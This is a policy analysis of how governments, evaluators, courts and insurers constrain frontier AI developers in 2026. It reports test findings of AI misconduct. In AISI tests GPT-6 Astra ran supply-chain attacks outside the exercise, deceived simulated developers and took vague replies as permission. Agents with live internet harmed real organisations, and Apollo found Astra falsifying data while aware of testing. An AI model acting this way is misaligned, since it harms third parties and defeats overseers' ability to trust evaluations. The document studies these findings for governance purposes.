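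Without published criteria, developers cannot know in advance whether they may release a model, and outsiders have no way to check whether officials treat developers equally. The Irish Times noted that the freeze did not cover OpenAI's leading models, despite their comparable abilities. The condition for lifting the order was also unclear. One official said fixing the bypass could end the dispute, while another told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

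Anthropic had itself called for the government to have power to block unsafe releases, but through a fair statutory process based on technical facts. After the dispute it proposed scoring each bypass on four criteria:

1. how much ability it adds beyond existing tools
2. how many kinds of attack it helps with
3. how little effort someone needs to turn it into an attack
4. how easily others could discover it

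According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same. With a published scale, each side would at least have to say which point it disputed. But Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so regulators would need to check it before relying on it.

### Requests that developers find hard to refuse

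Officials have since influenced other releases without a formal order. On 26 June, after a request from the administration, OpenAI said it would first offer its GPT-5.6 model to partners the government had approved (Wingrove and Metz 2026: *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). It released the model more widely in July.

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British government testers until American agencies had reviewed them, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A senior official said this policy applied to every new frontier model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that Anthropic did not give the British testers its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying it was available only to certain American organisations.

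These links are legally voluntary, but when Anthropic declined a request in June, it received an order the same day. Other developers now have good reason to treat a request as the first step towards an order. Anthropic has also promised to give officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to supply staff and computing capacity for the tests. It wants Congress to replace such arrangements with rules that apply to every developer.

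Officials can make requests quickly, adapt them to one model and drop them without a legal dispute. But the public may never learn what officials asked for or why, so outsiders cannot check whether a request served safety, industrial policy or a political grudge.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

A government can also constrain a developer as a customer. In March 2026, the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk over the company's limits on military use. Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. A federal judge temporarily blocked both actions on 27 March, according to Defense One's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*.

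The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety* reports that in mid-September Anthropic was still suing the Pentagon in a Washington court, and the department said its position had not changed. In June, officials told The Irish Times that the Pentagon and other agencies had continued to use Anthropic's most advanced models during the dispute.

The Pentagon used its power as a buyer to try to remove restrictions that a developer had placed on its own models. Three months later, Commerce stopped a release because it thought the same developer's restrictions were too weak. The departments were concerned with different uses, so their demands did not strictly contradict each other, but a developer could reasonably conclude that the government had no common view of what developers' safeguards were for.

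The designation also affected how people understood the export order. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right about Anthropic, while the administration insisted the two matters were unrelated. If developers think officials are retaliating, they may be less willing to report problems, which would weaken the feedback regulators need.

### The FTC inquiry and the White House accord

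On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. The FTC can order companies to answer questions and hand over documents. It used this power in 2024 to question Anthropic, OpenAI and their largest cloud investors about their partnerships. It can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could bring a case against a developer that misled customers about its safeguards. The commission cannot license models, and an investigation into past conduct would usually take far longer than releasing a model.

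The day before, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. These would fill gaps in the control structure if the auditor could publish its findings and the committee could stop a training run. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it morally binding.

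In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Unless Congress gives the force its own powers, it will depend on other agencies, such as Commerce, to compel a developer to do anything. It could still help by making one official responsible for coordinating those agencies, given how many departments were involved in June.

### What the states can require

The states have written laws specifically for frontier developers, while federal officials have mostly adapted older powers. These laws chiefly produce information.

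| Control action | Legal basis | Body | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation | Used |
| Inspect a model | None in SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | None | Missing |
| Order a change | Charity law | Attorneys general of Delaware and California | Lawsuit | Used, on OpenAI's structure |
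| Stop a release | None in SB 53 or the RAISE Act | Nobody | None | Missing |
| Punish | SB 53 | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Held but unused |
| Grant or refuse contracts | Procurement law and control of state devices | State governments | Lost business | Used |

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computer operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also send the state incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use.

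The duty to follow the framework makes a company's promises legally binding, but the company writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons. California can therefore punish a developer for breaking the rules the developer wrote but cannot make those rules stricter. The fines are also small for companies that can raise tens of billions of dollars. Bad publicity from a finding that a company had misled the state would probably hurt it more.

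New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours of determining that one occurred. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original version also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul negotiated a version much closer to California's law.

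Illinois legislators have addressed frontier AI in SB 315, and California legislators have addressed auditing in SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405, in its original form, would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Audits could supply the inspection that SB 53 lacks. But giving developers protection from lawsuits in exchange is a serious drawback, because a lenient certifier could weaken the courts' control without adding much of its own.

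States also decide what software their employees may use. In 2025, for example, New York and Texas banned software from the Chinese developer DeepSeek from government devices. Such a ban reduces the state's exposure to a model but has little effect on how the developer trains it.

The federal government may try to displace state law. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can pre-empt one, meaning override it with federal law.

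### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the most detailed proposal for giving the federal government power to stop a developer. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in June 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as co-author. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

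That power would cover activities that the June order did not. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so they are a poor way to stop an American company from using its own model in a badly isolated test. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could have applied to the test behind the Hugging Face intrusion. But Commerce would have needed to learn about the test in time, so the bill's reporting rules matter as much as the emergency power.

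The bill would also raise the bar for such an order to an imminent catastrophic risk. On the public evidence, Amazon's bypass would probably not have met that standard, so Commerce might have had to leave Fable on the market. People who think the June order was an overreaction would see this as an advantage, but a critic could answer that officials rarely have proof of catastrophe when they need to act.

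Whether the state laws survive depends on how a federal law pre-empts them. The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan, would have overridden state laws on AI development but preserved those on deployment. Much of SB 53 concerns development, so the draft could have overridden it. In November, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws less strict than the federal one, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). California could then keep any duties stricter than the federal ones.

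The redraft would also expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him, which could cost the bill some Republican support. But a federal law that removed the duties states impose on developers and let Commerce decide whether to replace them could leave developers less constrained than they are now.

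Other members of Congress have proposed different triggers for a shutdown:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Secretary order one after a model had caused certain catastrophic incidents.
- A bipartisan Senate proposal would let the government block the release of unsafe models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. It stalled before the elections.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up a new federal agency.

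Anthropic told California's governor in an October letter that the government should need court approval to block a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. It also opposed requiring developers to build switches that shut down a whole model, preferring to disable a single agent or cut off a customer. Court approval would protect developers from orders like the one in June, but it could take too long in an emergency. A temporary order that expired within days unless a judge extended it would address both concerns.

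### After the midterm elections

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January, with majorities that Lau and colleagues put at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 or more in the Senate. At the start of December, Congress had passed none of these bills. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

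Passing a law will remain difficult. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats will have. Trump rejected new AI rules in September and could veto a bill. Overriding the veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted, so even a united Democratic party would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Congress can investigate without the president's signature. Democrats will lead the committees that can issue subpoenas, and they have signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. They could ask OpenAI for records of the warnings that METR's reviewers did not get to examine, or ask Commerce for its reasons for the June order. A committee can give legislators and the public information that developers and officials have not shared, but it cannot stop a training run.

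The states may act sooner. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more state governments. They also won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Some of the people who wrote the state laws are moving to Washington, including Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, who won a seat in the House. He has proposed federal safety standards with independent verification and fines.

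## Safety institutes and outside evaluators

A government that can order a developer to withdraw a model needs to know when to do so. Safety institutes help by testing advanced models, often before their release. They are a strong feedback channel because few other outsiders have seen these models. But they have almost no power over developers. At most, an institute can publish its findings and hope that someone with more authority acts on them.

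The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have tested most of the leading American models. Private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research do similar work by agreement with developers.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the British institute in November 2023. It has no statutory powers and does not approve or ban models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. The government gave it £240 million in 2025, and its annual budget is about £66 million, according to Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

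AISI gets models through voluntary agreements with developers. It tests whether a model can carry out cyberattacks or help with biological and chemical weapons, whether it stays within its instructions, and how easily someone can defeat its safeguards. Developers often switch off some safeguards so that AISI can measure what the model could do without them. AISI also has a team that attacks the systems companies use to monitor their own agents, controls that outsiders rarely see.

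The developer receives the results and can fix problems before release. Ministers also hear about the results. In August 2025 the government made AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, the prime minister's AI adviser, reporting to him and the technology secretary (UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025)). But AISI's first report on trends in frontier AI was "not intended to make policy recommendations", according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

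AISI's access to new models depends on the US government as well as the developers. Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released on 1 September 2026 (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models until American agencies had reviewed them. By 12 October, AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told reporters that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

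### AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

The public record of AISI's work on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is detailed enough to follow the evaluation from start to finish. The evaluation arose from a series of accidents, including one of AISI's own. In July 2026, AISI gave agents live internet access during a cyber test so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It intended them to attack only a simulated network, but some acted against real people and organisations. OpenAI puts the number of events at 19, two of which involved its GPT-5.6 Sol. In another, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted to tamper with software that other people's systems depend on, which is known as a supply-chain attack. An evaluator that removes a model's safeguards becomes responsible for a dangerous process, which AISI failed to contain in this case.

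AISI then built a test for this kind of behaviour. It gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated every website, tool and person that Astra dealt with, so it could not reach anything real.

GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked software outside the exercise, and deceived simulated developers to do so. It completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval.

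Clearer instructions made the behaviour much less common. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports it in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out access more explicitly. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card, so the 12% and the later 29.2% may not cover the same runs.

The simulation made the test safe but weakened the evidence, because Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in them. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the finding is much less worrying. However, other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them, so this belief would not reliably protect real systems.

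OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with a system card that summarised AISI's findings. The public could therefore read about the problem 25 days before AISI published its own account. OpenAI's launch announcement left the findings out, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

The summary also omitted AISI's comparison with earlier models. OpenAI presented Astra as better aligned than Sol, and its own tests supported that. In one test, Sol attacked a planted target outside the exercise in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. AISI's test ranked the two models the other way round, and that disagreement is the episode's best argument for outside testing. Both results can be correct, because the scenarios differed, but on launch day readers had only the comparison that favoured Astra.

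The finding had no visible effect on the release. OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever customers use Astra with tools, but says it based this on its experience of running the model internally. AISI had not advised against a release, and it noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards, which were off during the test, are designed to block this behaviour. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, the day AISI published its post, but accounts of that decision credit the company's own researchers.

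OpenAI's leadership and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee could each have delayed Astra, but British ministers could not. A month later, Narayan urged developers not to release systems they could not control, as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports, but he had no power to compel them.

### Warning the people a model could harm

A later result reached the British government faster and had clearer effects. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. It expected the network to withstand every model released in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, once in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50 (Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

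The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. For example, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

AISI sent the findings to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, before publishing them on 1 December. On 30 November he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he had asked AISI to publish a letter briefing him on the risks (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The National Cyber Security Centre told British organisations to take obsolete systems offline and fix vulnerabilities within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

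Within two days, the test had led to advice for the people such a model might harm. The government acted on the networks it could influence but left GPT-6.2 Astra, which had already been on sale for two weeks, as it was. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*).

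### CAISI loses its public role

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute, which President Biden established through a 2023 executive order and the Trump administration renamed. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, and it tests unreleased models under agreements with developers. It expanded those agreements in May 2026 (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). The government also announced a multi-agency task force to test models before release, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

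CAISI was already losing influence. Fall got the job because the White House removed his predecessor, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Commerce also deleted a section of its website on testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

In June, Trump's executive order divided responsibility for testing among the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and others, instead of giving CAISI the central role. Some officials objected that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. Days after the order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one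 of the officials who did so.

Security agencies have advantages as testers because they know how attackers work and can compare a model with secret tools that CAISI may never see. But they also have uses for a dangerous model. The Center for AI Safety cites a *Financial Times* report that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos to conduct cyberattacks. An agency that wants to use a capability may judge its risks differently from one that only measures it.

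A detailed account of a model's weaknesses can help attackers, which is a good reason to keep some results secret. But some evaluations should be published, because without them Congress, customers and other companies cannot tell whether officials ignored a warning or restricted a harmless model.

Members of Congress from both parties complained. In June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)). In August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote to the Commerce Department about CAISI's unstable leadership and about reports that its latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered content manipulation (Khanna (2026)). The restriction evidently did not cover everything, because in July AISI published the two institutes' joint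 assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

Officials then decided to keep the government's new framework for evaluating models private too. Only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the tests are any good.

CAISI's evaluations could still affect one kind of decision, federal purchasing. NIST lists an agreement to support AI evaluation at the General Services Administration, which manages much of the federal government's purchasing. If purchasing officers refuse models that test badly, developers will lose sales, even though CAISI cannot give them orders.

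### Fable 5: cleared, then restricted

Commerce restricted Claude Fable 5 even though its own agencies had reportedly cleared the model days before its release. The Irish Times, which reported the clearance, did not name the agencies, though CAISI is the department's specialist in testing models.

The testers did not necessarily make a mistake. No test covers every possible attack, and Amazon's researchers reported a way round Fable's safeguards that the testers may not have tried. A department should be able to change its mind when it receives new evidence.

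Sending that evidence back to the testers would have been sensible, because they had just examined Fable and could have checked whether other models produced the same exploit. Anthropic later ran that comparison itself. Commerce may have consulted its testers privately, but officials sent the order one day after Amazon's warning, which left little time.

OpenAI went ahead with the Astra release after AISI found a serious problem, and Commerce blocked Fable even though its own testers had approved it. Neither had a published rule for acting on test results, so each could decide how much weight to give them.

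The same gap appeared later in June, when the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The request came from two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The offices cited security concerns, but outsiders could not check them against a CAISI evaluation.

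### Private evaluators

Developers also invite private organisations to test their models. Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way, although they look like a great improvement. It cited the short time it had for testing and Astra's awareness of being tested. At the highest reasoning setting, about half of Astra's samples included a statement that it might be in a test. A developer decides how long an evaluator has, so it can limit how much the evaluator learns without hiding anything.

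The table compares who funds each evaluator and who controls its work. None of these evaluators has the authority to stop a developer's work.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who decides on access | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | British government | Developers, with pressure from the White House | AISI; developers may publish a summary first |
| CAISI | US government | Developers | Restricted by the administration since June 2026 |
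| METR, on the Hugging Face intrusion | METR, with free use of OpenAI's models | OpenAI | METR, after OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| Apollo Research, on Astra | Not mentioned in OpenAI's account | OpenAI | OpenAI published a summary |

An evaluator that depends on a developer for money or access has a reason to avoid displeasing it. METR's team felt this pressure even though it took no payment for its Hugging Face review. Government funding solves only part of this problem, because AISI doesn't need OpenAI's money but still can't test a model that OpenAI withholds.

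In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would embed outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a developer could examine training runs and internal tests, which a three-day test of a nearly finished model doesn't cover. At OpenAI, they might have seen the agents' message board in May, well before the attack on Hugging Face.

Evaluators who saw a problem would still not have been able to stop the test. The promise also leaves the developer in charge of the arrangement unless a contract or law protects the evaluators from dismissal and lets them publish without the company's approval. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November review of the company, for example, made it harder for anyone else to check the conclusions. An embedded evaluator should at least be able to take an urgent warning directly to the board and to a regulator.

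*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have government examiners supervise frontier AI developers, modeled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. Accredited private firms could eventually share the work. Two firms would examine each type of risk, and the government would choose one of them so that a developer could not pick only lenient examiners. Only the government would judge whether a developer's safety framework was good enough.

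### Enforcement power and candour

Transformer argues that American testing has little influence over outcomes, and the events of 2026 mostly support this. An institute that cannot demand access to models may miss the most dangerous ones, and a developer can ignore findings it dislikes. ARI therefore proposes letting senior officials halt development, internal use or release in an emergency. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. CAISI would give technical advice, but other officials would issue the orders.

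The usual reply is that companies share more with a body that cannot punish them. AISI's access is some evidence for this. Developers let it test models without safeguards and attack their internal monitors, which goes well beyond the documents California's law requires. If any test could lead to a fine, a company's lawyers would probably advise it to hand over only what the law required.

Goodwill did not get AISI access to Mythos 5.1. The European Commission had gained access to Anthropic's latest models by June 2026, even though its AI Office can enforce the AI Act, so enforcement power does not necessarily keep an institution out. In the United States, evaluation that relies on developers' candour is only partly separate from the power to punish them. CAISI cannot penalise a developer, but it belongs to the department that threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties.

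Aviation offers a way to get both candid reports and enforcement, by giving the two jobs to separate agencies. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting pilots' confidential reports of near misses. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports. Pilots could then report without much fear of punishment. The FAA kept its power to inspect airlines and ground aircraft, so it did not have to rely on the voluntary reports.

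For frontier AI, a similar arrangement would give an institute a legal right to test models and publish its main findings, while a separate regulator could stop a release. Developers might still share less than they do now, since the institute would pass serious findings to the regulator. The regulator should also have to respond to those findings in writing by a deadline. If such a rule had covered Astra, someone outside OpenAI would have had to explain before 3 September why AISI's results did not justify a delay.

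## Courts, liability law and insurers

A court can force a developer to explain a decision under oath, but only after someone sues, and by then someone has usually been hurt. It can also order the developer to do something or stop doing it (an injunction), or to pay damages. Insurers cover such costs in return for a premium, so they can set conditions, charge more for a risky practice or refuse to cover it.

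| Controller | Control action | Controlled process | Feedback | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil court | Awards damages | The developer's finances | Evidence from both sides | Used over copyright; held but unused over deaths |
| Civil court | Grants an injunction | A product, a user's account | Evidence, reports of disobedience | Used |
| Civil court | Compels disclosure | The developer's records | Documents, testimony | Used |
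| Insurer | Sets conditions, prices or excludes a risk | The policyholder's conduct | Applications, audits, claims | Voluntary |

### Expected cost

Liability is meant to influence developers mainly through the prospect of future lawsuits. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets plans a release that has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. If it would certainly have to pay for that harm, its expected cost is $10 million. A safeguard that halves the risk saves it $5 million in expected costs, so it should be willing to spend $4 million on one.

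The incentive weakens if victims struggle to prove their case. If they have only a one in five chance of winning, the same safeguard saves the developer $1 million and is no longer worth $4 million. The incentive also weakens when the harm exceeds what the company can pay:

| | Harm of $1 billion | Harm of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm, at a 1% chance | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Most the company can pay | $10 billion | $10 billion |
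| Company's expected cost | $10 million | $100 million |
| Value to society of halving the risk | $5 million | $5 billion |
| Value to the company of halving the risk | $5 million | $50 million |

In the second case, a $200 million safeguard would benefit society by far more than it cost, but the company would lose money on it. The company would gain nothing from a measure that reduced the harm from $1 trillion to $100 billion, because either amount would bankrupt it.

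The largest developers have far more than $10 billion to lose. Investors valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion when it listed its shares, but much of that value depends on future earnings, which a disaster could wipe out. Shareholders would lose their investment but would not owe victims any damages the company couldn't pay.

To win, a victim often has to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary safety standards already carry legal weight for this reason. It cites a 1932 case in which an American court blamed a tugboat's owner for not carrying a working radio, even though most tugboats had none. A developer that ignored a well-known AI safety standard could face the same argument, even if its competitors ignored it too.

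### Punitive damages for uninsurable risk

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed ways to correct both weaknesses. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he objects that American law makes victims prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim. He would replace the negligence test with strict liability, which makes even a careful developer pay for the harm it causes. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he points out that the law already applies strict liability to blasting with dynamite.

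Strict liability alone can't make a developer pay for a harm too large for anyone to compensate. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore proposes that when a smaller accident reaches court, the developer should also pay for having risked a catastrophe.

Suppose a release has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $1 billion. It also has a one in ten chance of causing a related accident that costs $100 million. If courts add $10 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happens, the developer's expected cost rises by $1 billion, which gives it a reason to reduce the catastrophic risk, provided it can pay the $10 billion. Weil would also require liability insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026), which hosted a talk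 by him.

A developer might respond by preventing the small accidents without reducing the larger danger. Weil accepts this objection in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and would make the award depend heavily on how much efforts to prevent the smaller harm also reduce the catastrophic risk. This is the right correction in principle, but courts would have to estimate that effect as well as the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. If their estimate of that probability were ten times too low, the incentive would also be ten times too small.

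The US Constitution is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is a hundred times the compensation. The catastrophe could also happen before any smaller accident gives a court the chance to award punitive damages.

Weil says most objections come from people who doubt either the catastrophic risk or the proposal's political prospects. But Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who take the risk seriously, think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators have proper rules. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil replies that liability directly addresses the core problem, the risk that developers impose on others. He has a good case for ordinary accidents. But when harms are too large for any company to pay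 for, his proposal depends on a calculation that no court has tried, while a regulator could require safeguards in advance.

### Suits over deaths

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She wrote that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", according to Futurism. She also allowed Garcia to pursue Google for its part in developing the technology, ABC7 News reported in *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*.

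Conway ruled only on whether the case could continue, so Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia, goes too far when it takes the ruling to mean that the chatbot's output is not protected speech. It also takes the ruling to mean that the chatbot is a product. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no appeal court will decide either question in this case.

OpenAI faces many more suits. Matthew and Maria Raine blame ChatGPT for the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. OpenAI blames his misuse of the chatbot (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*). A California Superior Court judge grouped the Raines' case with eleven others and paused arguments over whether the claims were legally valid until a coordinating judge took over (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, not a product (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026).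 If the court agrees, the plaintiffs could lose the claims that rest on product liability law.

The table shows how long the Garcia and Raine cases took.

| | Garcia | Raine |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 28 February 2024 | 11 April 2025 |
| Lawsuit | 22 October 2024, 237 days later | 26 August 2025, 137 days later |
| First substantive ruling | 21 May 2025, after another 211 days | None by 4 August 2026, after another 343 days |
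| Total | 448 days | More than 480 days |
| Models released meanwhile | At least five, by Google | At least eight, by OpenAI |

Google's five models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2.0 Flash, 2.0 Flash-Lite, 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, some as previews. OpenAI's were GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. By 4 August, the judge in the grouped cases was approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). OpenAI had already retired GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, from ChatGPT.

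The companies changed their products much sooner. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats in November 2025, before it settled. Bad publicity and pressure from politicians probably contributed to these changes alongside the lawsuits.

Later suits involve harm to people other than the user. After a mass shooting in Canada, victims' lawyers argued that OpenAI should have warned the authorities about the attacker. OpenAI replied in November 2026 that it should not have the same duty as a psychotherapist (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). It has also asked a Florida court to dismiss claims over a university shooting (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

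Social media litigation offers plaintiffs some encouragement. In June 2026, a California judge upheld a jury's verdict that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child through the design of their products. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* notes that the judge distinguished design from content, since American law often shields platforms from liability for content. Meta expects to win on appeal.

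Most of these cases concern a released product, so they put little direct pressure on training. One exception is Iowa's suit, one of eight that state attorneys general filed in October. It includes a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

### Injunctions and disclosure

Courts can move quickly when a request is narrow. On 9 April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. Four days later, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a further hearing and to give her lawyers his chat logs that week, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had suspended the account the day before she sued, so the order mainly prevented the company from restoring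 it.

Other requests would affect a whole product. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that the parents of Habib, who killed himself in April 2026, want OpenAI to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party has verified its safety. If a court agreed, it would give an outside evaluator some of the authority that safety institutes lack. There is no public record of a court stopping a frontier training run.

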